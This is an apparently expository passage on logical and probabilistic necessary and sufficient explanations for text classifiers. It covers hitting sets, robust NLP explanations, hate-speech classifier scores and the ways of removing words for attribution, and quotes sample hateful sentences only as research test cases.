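The result implies that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some necessary one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. In the film review, "slow" belongs to neither kind, because its presence never helps the positive class. A feature that can flip the class by itself, such as "great", appears in every sufficient reason. The result covers only the question "why this class and not any other?". With three or more classes, the changes that lead to one particular contrast class are not enough to recover the sufficient reasons.

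It also helps with computation, because necessary reasons are easier to find. Ignatiev and colleagues report that the number of logical checks needed to find one grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number needed to find a sufficient reason grows linearly in the worst case. Finding a smallest hitting set is hard in general, but according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), modern solvers can do it in practice, and this approach is often faster than searching for the smallest sufficient reason directly.

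Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient reason and every necessary reason for classifiers made of many small decision trees. One of their six data sets consisted of emails labelled as spam or not. Each email had on average 8.1 sufficient reasons and 10.6 necessary ones, and listing them took 2.9 seconds. The necessary reasons were smaller, averaging 2.3 features against 4.6 for the sufficient ones. But to make this feasible, the researchers had cut each email down to its ten most influential words.

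### When only some replacements flip the class

A necessary reason in the logical sense is weaker than the standard this section began with. It requires only that some change to the features flips the class, not that every change does. When a word is either present or absent, only one change is possible, so the two standards give the same result. They differ when the word can be replaced with another. "Great" is a necessary reason for the review's class because replacing it with "awful" flips the class, although replacing it with "wonderful" does not.

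Ji and Darwiche fix this by allowing a reason to name several values. Blood type A is part of Susan's sufficient reason, but type B would have worked equally well, so the more informative reason is that Susan is over 55 and has type A or B. Their improved necessary reasons describe a property whose loss flips the decision, no matter how it is lost. In the review, that property is having "great" or "wonderful" as the first word. The other five words and the bias add up to −0.2, and no vocabulary word besides these two has a positive weight, so any other first word gives a negative classification. This form is closer to what a reader wants to know because it shows that the positive decision requires a word of praise but not "great" specifically.

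### Guarantees for neural networks

Neural networks that read words in order raise a different problem because their features are the positions in the text, and each position can hold any word. In the example review, putting "awful" in any one of the six positions makes the score negative, even if it replaces "slow". Each position is therefore a necessary reason by itself, and only the entire review includes all six. The score is guaranteed to stay positive against every possible replacement only if the whole review is kept fixed, which makes the guarantee trivial.

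La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, avoid this by limiting the replacements. They define a region around each word's embedding and look for the smallest set of words that, when kept fixed, preserves the class wherever the other words move within their regions. The region is either all points within a distance ε (epsilon) of the word or the smallest box that encloses the embeddings of its k nearest neighbours. For the review fragment "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation was already the whole text when ε was 0.1. They preferred the boxes for most experiments because k is easier to interpret and the checks run faster.

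One of their two algorithms uses hitting sets:

1. The program proposes a set of words to hold fixed, starting with none.
2. A verifier, which is software that proves properties of neural networks, determines whether any movement of the other words changes the class.
3. If the class can change, the verifier returns an example, and the program records which words moved.
4. The program then proposes the smallest set that includes at least one word from every recorded example, and runs the verifier again.
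5. If the verifier proves that no movement changes the class, the current set is the explanation.

Examples that change only a few words are the most useful, because there are fewer ways to produce them. Generating such examples in batches cut the time for one short tweet from more than two hours to under three minutes.

The guarantee covers inputs that no text could produce, because a box contains many points that are not the embedding of any word. It may fail only because the class changes at one of those points. But the guarantee covers few of the word replacements most likely to change the class. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on the sentiment task itself, which pulls words of the same sentiment together, so the neighbours of a word of praise will be mostly other words of praise.

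The same method can test for bias. The user lists words that should not matter, such as a director's name, and the program looks for an explanation without them. If none exists, changing only those words within their regions can change the class, so the decision depends on them. Every explanation of one network's classification of "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida" included "Derrida".

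La Malfa and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchors, a widely used method that looks for words that preserve the class with high probability when a language model rewrites the others. On film reviews and tweets, this probability averaged between 0.971 and 0.996. Yet for one kind of network, only 12.5% of the explanations held throughout the region on the reviews and 7.5% on the tweets. For the other kind, the figures were 0% and 5.4%. Anchors offers no guarantee that its explanations hold throughout the region, as La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation can preserve the class with high probability even if a few rare rewritings flip it.

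Proof takes a lot of computation. With distance-based regions, the faster algorithm took about 8 seconds per text when ε was 0.01 and about 42 minutes when it was 0.1. These experiments used texts of at most 100 words, word embeddings of five numbers each, and networks with at most 20,000 parameters. BERT, a common basis for text classifiers, has about 110 million parameters.

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network is NP-complete even for the baseline kind, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The robust kind is in a class of problems believed to be even harder. Even guaranteeing an answer close to the smallest size is intractable in general. They therefore train the network to produce its own explanation. The network outputs a class, along with a score for each feature, and the features with high scores form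 the proposed reason. During training, the network then classifies the input a second time with all other features replaced. One penalty applies if the class changes, and another grows with the size of the reason, because the network could otherwise always choose the full input. This method produces short explanations quickly, but it cannot explain a classifier already trained in the ordinary way.

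### From guarantees to probabilities

Few words in ordinary language would pass the strict test. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) considers a definition under which a word is a legitimate clue to a label only if it is sufficient in any context, but notes that this may be too strict because context can arguably alter the effect of any word. The natural way to relax the test is to measure how often the class holds. The link between the two kinds of reason partly survives this change. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves a hitting-set result relating sets of features that probably preserve the class to sets that probably change it.

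*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines two probabilities over a chosen collection of texts, called the context. A word's probability of sufficiency for a class is the share of texts containing the word that get that class. Its probability of necessity is the share of texts with that class that contain the word. The paper compares these to precision and recall, which for a search engine are the share of results that are relevant and the share of relevant documents that it finds.

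The philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the same terms differently, by the effect of changing a text. For Pearl, necessity is the probability that removing the word would change the class, given that the text has both the word and the class. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the word would produce the class, given that the text has neither.

The two definitions can be compared on the film review by keeping or deleting "great", "wonderful" and "slow" in every combination. This gives eight texts, five of them positive.

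| Word | Sufficiency (Watson) | Necessity (Watson) | Sufficiency (Pearl) | Necessity (Pearl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| wonderful | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| slow | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

The recall-like definition gives "slow" a necessity of 0.4 because the word appears in two positive texts. Both are positive because of "great", and deleting "slow" never makes a positive text negative, so Pearl's definition gives it a necessity of zero. Pearl's definition is safer for someone who wants to know how a word affected the classification.

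The recall-like version works better for judging a whole list of explanations, which is how Watson and colleagues use it. Their program finds all minimal sets of features whose sufficiency reaches a threshold, then counts how many texts in the class contain at least one of those sets. At a threshold of 0.9, only "great" qualifies, and it appears in four of the five positive texts. At 0.7, "wonderful" also qualifies, and all five texts contain at least one of the two words. A single pertinent positive doesn't show how much of the classifier's behaviour it leaves out.

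One test used a neural network that wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. "Read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive label, and replacing any one of them with "plate" changed the label to negative. The usual placeholder for an unknown word was unsuitable because the network classed the placeholder itself as positive.

The program examines every combination of features, so the researchers looked only at sentences of ten words or fewer. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, and 20 have more than a million. For spam emails, they treated each part, such as the sender's address, the subject line or the first sentence, as one feature. They see the limit as an advantage because people cannot use an explanation with dozens of parts. But it means the program cannot answer most questions about individual words in a text of ordinary length.

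*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) estimates a feature's necessity and sufficiency with a program that searches for counterfactuals. Necessity is how often the program reaches the other class when it can change only that feature. Sufficiency is how often it reaches the other class when it can change every feature, minus how often it does so when it can change every feature except that one.

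They applied these measures to the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest in three tabular datasets on incomes and loans. SHAP is another attribution method, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. In the German credit data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Sufficiency was close to zero there and in the income data. A high attribution therefore does not mean a feature is necessary or sufficient.

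The sufficiency figures are low partly because the program searches for a combination that changes the class. A good search finds one if it exists, so the measure is closer to the logicians' worst case than to an average. With "great" held fixed in the review, the program would only have to put "awful" somewhere else to change the class, and the sufficiency of "great" would be zero. It was 1 in the table above, and both figures are correct because they refer to different sets of alternative texts.

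### Scoring the words of "I hate women"

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, adapted Pearl's definitions to text and applied them to hate speech detection. In their example, "I hate women", a mention of women or another protected group should be necessary for a good classifier to flag the text, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But the word "women" should not be enough to flag a text. Its necessity should therefore be fairly high and its sufficiency low, and a single importance score cannot express that difference.

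Let f be the classifier, y its verdict on the original text and y′ the other verdict. The word in question is a, a replacement for it is a′, and c is a text similar to the original. The two scores are

N = P( f(c with a′ in place of a) = y′ | c contains a, and f(c) = y )

S = P( f(c with a in place of a′) = y | c contains a′, and f(c) = y′ )

A word's necessity, N, is the probability that replacing the word changes the verdict, among similar texts that have the word and the original verdict. Its sufficiency, S, is the probability that inserting the word produces the original verdict, among similar texts that have neither the word nor that verdict. The program does not enforce the conditions on the verdict, f(c), because finding enough texts that satisfy them for every word would take too long.

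Instead, it masks random subsets of the words and has a language model fill the gaps. It scores the necessity of "women" using the rewritings in which "women" was masked, alone or with other words, and its sufficiency using those in which "women" stayed and other words were masked.

Each rewriting gets more weight the better it isolates the word. If k words are masked, the weight for necessity is 1/k, which divides any change in the prediction equally among the masked words. For sufficiency, the weight is 1/(n − k), where n is the number of words in the text, which divides the credit among the words left in place. If only "women" remains, it gets all the credit. The program also subtracts a baseline from the sufficiency score, so a word gets no credit for a prediction the classifier would have made anyway.

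Three imaginary classifiers show how to read the scores. Suppose the program tries every subset of the three words once, and the replacements never include "hate" or the name of a group.

| The classifier flags | Necessity of "women" | Sufficiency of "women" |
|---|---|---|
| every text with "hate" | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| every text with "women" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| only texts with both words | 1.00 | 0.25 |

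The third classifier is the best of the three, and only the scores taken together show this. The method can also give credit to words that a classifier ignores. The classifier in the first row ignores "women" completely, yet the word's necessity is 0.36, because some rewritings replaced "hate" at the same time. Dividing by k reduces this misplaced credit but does not remove it. Something similar probably happened in a published example, "These women disgust me so much", where "so" has a necessity of 0.50. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing words and classifiers than as literal probabilities.

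The language model that fills the gaps is a version of GPT-2 that can write one to seven tokens (words or pieces of words) in each gap. Balkır and colleagues trained it on 130,430 posts and comments from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites that human labellers had judged harmless. Given "women" and two gaps, a model trained on all posts might write a hateful sentence, because hateful remarks often surround the names of certain groups. Even a perfect classifier would flag that sentence, and "women" would wrongly appear sufficient. Filling the gaps with harmless text makes it more likely that a flag is due to the word that stayed.

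### Six classifiers and two kinds of false alarm

The researchers tested the scores on six BERT classifiers, two trained on each of three data sets. In each pair, one classifier learned to detect hate speech and the other to detect abusive language in general, which need not target a protected group. This report names each data set after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

The test sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of short texts designed to reveal weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. The program scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in 120 openly hateful sentences, such as "I hate [group]" and "[group] are scum", using about 100 rewritings per word for each score. It included only sentences the classifier had correctly flagged. The researchers then measured how often each classifier flagged sentences that are not hate speech, to see whether the scores predicted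 these errors.

They expected that if a group's name was sufficient, the classifier would also flag harmless sentences about that group, such as "I live with two [group]" or "I love [group]".

| Classifier | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
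| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Five of the six classifiers flagged more than three quarters of the harmless sentences about Muslims, and for those five the sufficiency of "Muslims" was at least 0.74. The sixth had by far the lowest sufficiency and the fewest errors.

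This agreement is not very surprising, because the two tests are nearly the same. The sufficiency score comes from keeping a group's name and surrounding it with harmless text, and the error rate comes from harmless sentences that contain the name. The agreement does show that machine-written rewrites of hateful sentences can stand in for harmless sentences that people wrote for the purpose.

The researchers also expected that a classifier with low necessity for group names would flag hostile remarks about anyone or anything.

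| Classifier | Necessity of "women" | Necessity of "Muslims" | Flagged: abuse of other groups | Flagged: abuse of individuals | Flagged: abuse of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.89 | 19% | 15% | 5% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.65 | 45% | 72% | 37% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.91 | 37% | 18% | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.83 | 26% | 28% | 14% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.97 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
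| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.82 | 40% | 61% | 0% |

The results at the extremes fit the expected pattern. The Founta abuse classifier, which has the lowest necessity scores, flagged 37% of remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", while the Vidgen hate classifier, which has the highest, flagged almost nothing. Between these extremes, the scores are less informative. The Davidson and Vidgen abuse classifiers have nearly the same necessity scores, yet one flagged 28% of abuse aimed at individuals and the other 61%. A classifier trained to find any kind of abuse also isn't making a mistake when it flags "You make me sick", so only the column for objects shows clear errors for all six classifiers.

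A third expectation was that group names would be less necessary for abuse than for hate speech. This held in five of the six comparisons. The exception was "women" in the Davidson data, where necessity was 0.82 for the abuse classifier and 0.58 for the hate speech classifier.

Ordinary attributions did not reflect some of these differences. SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same average score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, although the first flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the second flagged 22%. The word's sufficiency scores in the two classifiers were 0.82 and 0.41. LIME gave the word an average score of −0.002 in the Davidson hate classifier, which would suggest that it hardly mattered, but that classifier also flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

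### Which texts to average over

All these probabilities depend on which texts someone chose to average over, and this is the obvious objection to them. In the eight versions of the film review, "great" had a sufficiency of 1. If "awful" also appears in half of the texts, the classifier labels those texts negative, and the sufficiency of "great" drops to 0.5 even though the classifier hasn't changed. Watson and colleagues accept that a poor model of the data can lead to poor explanations, and say that no method is immune to this. The hate speech study deliberately uses rewritings that represent what harmless posts look like rather than what people post.

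Balkır and colleagues reply that anyone can read the rewritings and decide whether to trust the scores. Attributions come with no comparable evidence. The researchers inspected the rewritings and found that most were inoffensive and varied, but that their quality was mixed and tended to fall as the number of gaps rose. Some went beyond what HateCheck's designers had thought to test, with a group's name replaced not only by people and objects but also by events and activities, as in "I hate surprises" and "I hate crying".

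Inspecting the rewritings can catch nonsense, but it is a weak check on the scores. The study used 66,120 rewritings, more than anyone would read, and a reader who finds each sentence plausible still cannot tell whether the mixture contains too many of one kind, which would shift the average. A more practical test is to repeat the calculation with different replacements. When the researchers replaced the generated words with BERT's mask symbol, necessity fell for every classifier, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19, while sufficiency hardly changed. The general pattern across classifiers stayed the same, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single score.

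The hate speech scores also apply only to words in the text. The language model may fill a gap with a new word that changes the classification, but the method attributes the change to the word that was replaced. If "I hate women" becomes "I hate surprises" and is no longer flagged, the program records that "women" was necessary and gives no score to "surprises". The guaranteed explanations of La Malfa and colleagues have the same restriction, since they select from the words of the input.

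Balkır and colleagues choose not to explain the majority class. They consider it hard to say why "I would like some coffee" is not hate speech, and they cite Miller's finding that people ask for explanations of selected, surprising events. This choice is reasonable for a moderator who reviews flagged posts, but less so for someone who reported a post and wants to know why the classifier let it through. The classifier may have labeled that post harmless only because some word is missing, and a method that scores the words present cannot identify the missing one.

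## What takes the place of a removed word

To test whether a word matters, a program has to run the classifier on the text without that word. It can delete the word or replace it with a neutral marker or a different word. The accounts of necessity and sufficiency differ on which method to use, and the choice can reverse the test's result.

If "great" is deleted from "Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot", the word-count classifier no longer labels the review positive, so "great" is necessary by that test. Replacing "great" with a marker for an unknown word gives the same result, because the marker has no weight. But replacing it with "wonderful" keeps the label positive, so by that test "great" is not necessary.

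Deletion and markers can also give different results. With the classifier that averages word embeddings and has a bias of −0.3, deleting every word except "wonderful" gives a score of 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. Replacing the other five words with zero-weight markers instead gives an average of 1.3/6 and a score of about −0.08. "Wonderful" is therefore sufficient under deletion but not when markers are used.

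Images allow a milder form of removal than text does. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests explanations for models that answer questions about images. It blurs regions of the image but replaces words in the question with padding, the filler used to make texts equal in length.

### Deleting words until the class changes

*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) explains a document's class by a set of its words. The set must pass a test of necessity, in which deleting all of its words changes the class but deleting only some of them does not. The paper uses word counts, so deleting a word sets its count to zero. This is harmless because most counts are already zero.

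The search first deletes each word on its own. It then takes the word whose deletion moved the score furthest towards the other class and tries deleting each remaining word along with it, and so on. It never adds words to a set whose deletion already changes the class. For a classifier that adds up weights, the first explanation it finds has the fewest words possible.

For the example review, that explanation is "great". The shorter review "Great cast, wonderful score" scores 2.8, and no single deletion changes its class. It still scores 0.8 without "great" and 1.5 without "wonderful". The explanation is therefore both words, although either one alone would keep the review positive.

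Real documents contain far more of this redundancy. Martens and Provost explained a classifier that marks web pages as adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. The vocabulary had 73,730 words. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, the search found explanations for 84% of the pages for a linear classifier, and the smallest explanation for a page averaged about 15 words. One page needed only four deletions: "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult".

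The search explained 90% of the pages wrongly marked as adult but only 76% of those rightly marked. Some pages contain so much evidence that deleting 30 words leaves the class unchanged, so the search can fail to explain the clearest cases. A later method, in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023), looks for words whose removal sharply lowers the classifier's confidence, even if the class stays the same.

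Martens and Provost mostly leave the default class unexplained, but they ran the search on 46 adult pages that the classifier had wrongly classified as non-adult. One of these pages had 198 different words, and deleting "watch" and "bikini" was enough to change its classification to adult, because those two words had outweighed the evidence on the rest of the page.

Researchers still use deletion with large language models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the example of a question that comes with the hint "B". Deleting the hint shows whether the model's answer depended on it.

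### Keeping words until the class returns

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, test sufficiency instead. A sufficient input subset is a smallest set of words that keeps the classifier's score above a chosen threshold when a mask replaces all the others. It is close to a pertinent positive. The main differences are that the threshold can be set to require a confident prediction, and that the mask is the average of all the word vectors in the vocabulary, whereas the 2018 contrastive method uses zero.

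The program masks one word at a time, always choosing the word whose loss lowers the score least, until it has masked the whole text. Then it restores words in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. It masks this subset of restored words and repeats the search on the rest of the text, as long as the rest still gets the same class.

If masked words count as absent, the program finds "great" first and "wonderful" second in "Great cast, wonderful score". Finding both words is more informative than finding a single pertinent positive, because it shows that the review contains two separate grounds for the decision. If the classifier already assigns the same class to an input made entirely of masks, the program returns nothing. Carter and colleagues defend this by arguing that no particular feature of the text is responsible for a default decision.

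They tried the method on a neural network that predicts how reviewers rate a beer's aroma. For half of the reviews, the subset contained at most 3.9% of the words. When the program restored words in the order given by LIME or Integrated Gradients, two attribution methods, that figure rose to more than 7%.

Carter and colleagues also compared masks by replacing a random word in a random review, 10,000 times. Using the average vector or a word drawn at random from the training texts hardly changed the prediction. Deleting the word, or replacing it with a vector of zeros or with padding, changed it more. They conclude that these last three methods carry information of their own. That is a good reason to distrust them for this network, but a mask that changes predictions very little on average could still mislead in a particular sentence.

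### Leaving the opposing words in place

When the program masks the words of a favourable review, it generally starts with those that count against the verdict. In the example review, it masks "slow" first because this raises the score from 1.8 to 2.8. It then tests the remaining words with no words left that count against the verdict.

Florentin Jiechieu Kameni and Norbert Tsopze argue in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* against testing supporting words without opposing ones, because supporting words alone will naturally produce the class and most real texts contain both kinds. They define a sufficient set as a group of supporting features that preserves the class when all other supporting features are switched off and all opposing features stay. A necessary feature is a supporting feature that changes the class when it alone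 is switched off.

"Wonderful" scores 0.8 alone, so it passes the original test, but it scores −0.2 beside "slow", so it fails the stricter one. "Great" passes both, scoring 1.5 alone and 0.5 beside "slow".

The difference can also change which words Carter and colleagues' program returns. The review "Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot, not funny" scores 0.6. Their program would return only "great", because "great" alone scores 1.5 and the review is negative without it. But "great" together with "slow" and "not" scores −0.7. With those two words present, the review is positive only if it contains both "great" and "wonderful", so the stricter test returns both.

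For a classifier that adds up weights, the stricter test is equivalent to a deletion test, in which a set of supporting words is sufficient exactly when deleting the other supporting words leaves the class unchanged. The smallest sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the sets that Martens and Provost look for, if the program deletes only supporting words. In the last review, deleting either "great" or "wonderful" changes the class, so a sufficient set has to contain both.

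The stricter test also has a weakness, because someone must first decide which words are opposing. This is easy when each word has a fixed weight, but in a neural network "bad" may usually count against a review and count for it after "not". Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze sort the features with an attribution method, so any error in the attribution carries over into the sufficient set.

### The procedure for convolutional networks

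The method applies to convolutional networks, which pass a set of filters over a text. Each filter responds to phrases of a fixed length, here one, two or three words, and the network keeps only the filter's strongest response. Each filter therefore picks out one phrase, and several filters may pick out the same one.

The program computes each phrase's contribution to the class with a modified form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The original formula divides each contribution by their total, which reverses every sign when the total is negative. If four inputs contribute −3, 2, 1 and −1, the total is −1 and the first input gets a share of 3, as if it supported the class most strongly. The modified formula divides by the sum of the absolute values, 7, so the first input gets −0.43.

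With more than two classes, the program calculates a phrase's relevance to a class by subtracting its average contribution to the other classes from its contribution to that class. In the question "Who was the star witness at the Senate Watergate hearings?", "who" contributes 0.37 to the class for questions about people and −0.14 on average to the other five, so its relevance is 0.51.

To find a sufficient set, the program goes through the supporting phrases from weakest to strongest. It turns off each phrase by zeroing the filters that selected it, and drops the phrase from the set if the predicted class stays the same. The search ends when the class changes.

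Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze tried this on TREC-QA, a collection of questions sorted by the type of answer they require. The network classified "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?" as asking for a number. "Far", "Denver" and "from Denver" supported that class, but "far is" and "how far is" were sufficient together. In "When did Hawaii become a state?", "when did" was both sufficient and necessary. In "How tall is the building?", "how tall" was sufficient, but no phrase was necessary.

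In a film review, the sufficient phrases were "best", "best scene" and "best scene in". Deleting the word "best" would remove all three of these overlapping phrases, but switching off one phrase leaves the other two active. A word can therefore be necessary even when no single phrase containing it is. This may be why some of the examples have no necessary phrase.

Switching off filters avoids feeding the network a broken sentence, but it does not show what would happen if the phrase were missing. Without the phrase it responds to most strongly, a filter would respond to the next best one, and its output would usually not be zero. The paper supports the method with individual sentences and does not measure how its sufficient sets compare with those of Carter and colleagues. The case against testing words without the words that oppose them therefore rests on logic, and the examples illustrate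 it.

### One sentence and five replacements

Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, a demonstration for the Alibi software mentioned earlier, shows the effect of the replacement. It uses a logistic regression on word counts to classify a review that calls a film "visually flashy but narratively opaque" and an "emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". The model classifies the review as negative. The demonstration then uses Anchors, the method that La Malfa and colleagues checked, to find words that keep the classification negative in at least 95% of altered sentences.

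| What the program puts in | Words needed to keep the class | Share of altered sentences that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| an unknown-word marker | flashy | 0.99 |
| similar words | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
| only the most similar words | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| a language model's words, all gaps filled at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| a language model's words, one gap at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

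"Flashy" seems to guarantee a negative label only when the removed words can't be replaced with praise. The language model filled some of the gaps with phrases such as "deeply enjoyable" and "highly imaginative", and the classifier labelled those sentences positive.

The rows differ because one tests whether "flashy" is enough when the sentence has fewer other words, and the other tests whether it is enough when the sentence has different ones. Strange input is not the cause, since a classifier that counts words ignores a marker outside its vocabulary, so using one has the same effect as deleting the word. The demonstration covers only one sentence, and the exact words might change from run to run because Anchors relies on random samples.

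### Fragments that people cannot read

Another problem is that neural networks can respond confidently to a text that has lost its meaning. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they call input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to a network for as long as the prediction stays the same. One network read a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

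The experiments used three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about a picture, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The shortened texts averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People scored 32 out of 100 on the shortened questions about passages, compared with 81 for the full questions. When asked to choose between a shortened text and one with words deleted at random, people were almost evenly divided.

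"Did" is a good explanation by the definition of sufficiency, because the network gives the same answer when no other word of the question remains. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training never trains a network to have low confidence on nonsense. Another possible cause is the passage, which stayed in place throughout. The network may tend to give one answer for that passage whatever the question is. "Did" would then resemble "cast" in a review that already belongs to the default class.

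In one example, the network had to answer "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" from a passage about two teams. "Broncos" was removed first because the network's answer depended on it least. No person could have answered the question after that, but the network remained confident until almost no words were left. Deletion exposed a real fault in the network, which hardly used the team's name.

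Prompts for large language models can also often be cut heavily without changing the content of the output. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a program that shortened prompts containing worked examples while preserving that content. It removed 65% of the characters on average, and 79% and 86% for two models with about 70 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence of a fault than the single word "did", because worked examples often repeat one another and a capable model may not need them.

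### Texts unlike the training data

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that, for a given trained network, there is no doubt that changing the words caused the prediction to change. They therefore find one common version of the complaint about deletion too weak, namely that deletion makes the text strange, so nobody can tell whether the classifier reacted to the lost word or to the strangeness.

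Their own objection is that readers expect an explanation to describe what a network learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by masking the word. The explanation depends on the network's output for the mask, and the mask never appeared in the training data for this task. That output depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from, so the explanation reflects those accidents.

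Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the words with the mask token or excluded the removed positions from the network's attention. Accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token, and up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with excluded positions. Averaging over replacement words predicted by a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

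That last result does not prove that suggested words make a text unfamiliar. Replacing "great" with "awful" can give a natural sentence whose correct label is different, and a classifier that labels it correctly would then lose accuracy on this test. The test is fairer to methods that only remove information.

Hase and colleagues then trained with an extra copy of each text, which had 50% to 95% of its words removed but kept the same label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

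Sufficient subsets also became harder to find on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary training, a random search found subsets that left the network slightly more confident than the full text did. After the new training, the best subsets it found lowered the network's confidence by about 15 points. Some of the apparent sufficiency had come from how the network behaved on kinds of input it had not been trained on. The sufficiency scores changed much less on the other data sets.

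Feng and colleagues had tried nearly the opposite remedy, training networks to have low confidence on reduced texts. Accuracy barely changed, and the average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. A network trained their way should have low confidence when given only "did", whereas one trained with Hase's method learns to predict as well as it can from whatever words remain. Both remedies produce a new network, so they cannot explain a decision that an old one already made.

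### Recent tests on language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, asked whether the evaluation of an explanation depends on how words are removed. They kept the top fifth of a text's words, as ranked by an attribution method, and compared them with 50 random sets of the same size. For each set, they either deleted all other words or replaced them with words from other texts, excluding replacements that obviously indicate a class. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve the prediction less well than the top-ranked words.

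The test covered seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with substitute words, so the same explanations looked much better than chance or slightly worse, depending on the method. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rate was about 77% with both methods.

The Llama result was the most extreme. Switching methods moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. On short texts, the median gap between the methods was only 1.7 points, and deletion usually gave the higher rate. On long film reviews, substitution gave the higher rate for most models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it more than filling it with unrelated words. Their substitutes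 do not make fluent sentences either, so both methods damage the text.

Mask tokens did far worse on GPT-2. In a small test with 100 short reviews, the win rate was 60% with deletion and 13% with an unknown-word token. This fits the argument about unfamiliar inputs, since BERT was trained to fill in masked words and GPT-2 was not. A removal method that works well for one kind of model may not work well for another.

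Some recent work still treats masks as neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) justifies using a mask token for large language models by arguing that it removes a word's meaning without making the input unfamiliar. The GPT-2 result is a reason to check that for each model. *COFT* (2026), which aims to make language models' reasoning fairer, gives a more specific reason to use masks. Deleting a mention of someone's identity changes the grammar, and naming another identity adds a new attribute. Replacing the mention with a row of masks of the same length keeps every other word in its position.

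Another proposal is to correct the classifier's output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that recognises a brain tumour but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out. They measure such shifts by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after random removals. They then adjust the class scores with a small formula, fitted so that predictions on damaged inputs match those on the originals. They also tested this method on Llama 3.1, using medical exam questions with some words replaced by a placeholder. Across their tests, they report that it matches or beats more demanding remedies such as retraining.

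However, a shift towards one class sometimes reflects how the classifier works rather than an error. The word-count classifier defaults to negative, so removing enough words from any favourable review changes its class to negative. A correction that hid this would make the explanation less accurate.

### Tasks with a known rule

Removal methods would be easier to judge on a task whose rule the researchers know. Carter and colleagues came close to this with networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Biologists have catalogued the short DNA patterns that many of these proteins recognise. Across 422 data sets, the sufficient subsets matched the known patterns more closely than rival explanations did. But the catalogue describes what the proteins recognise, and a network could predict binding accurately from some other clue.

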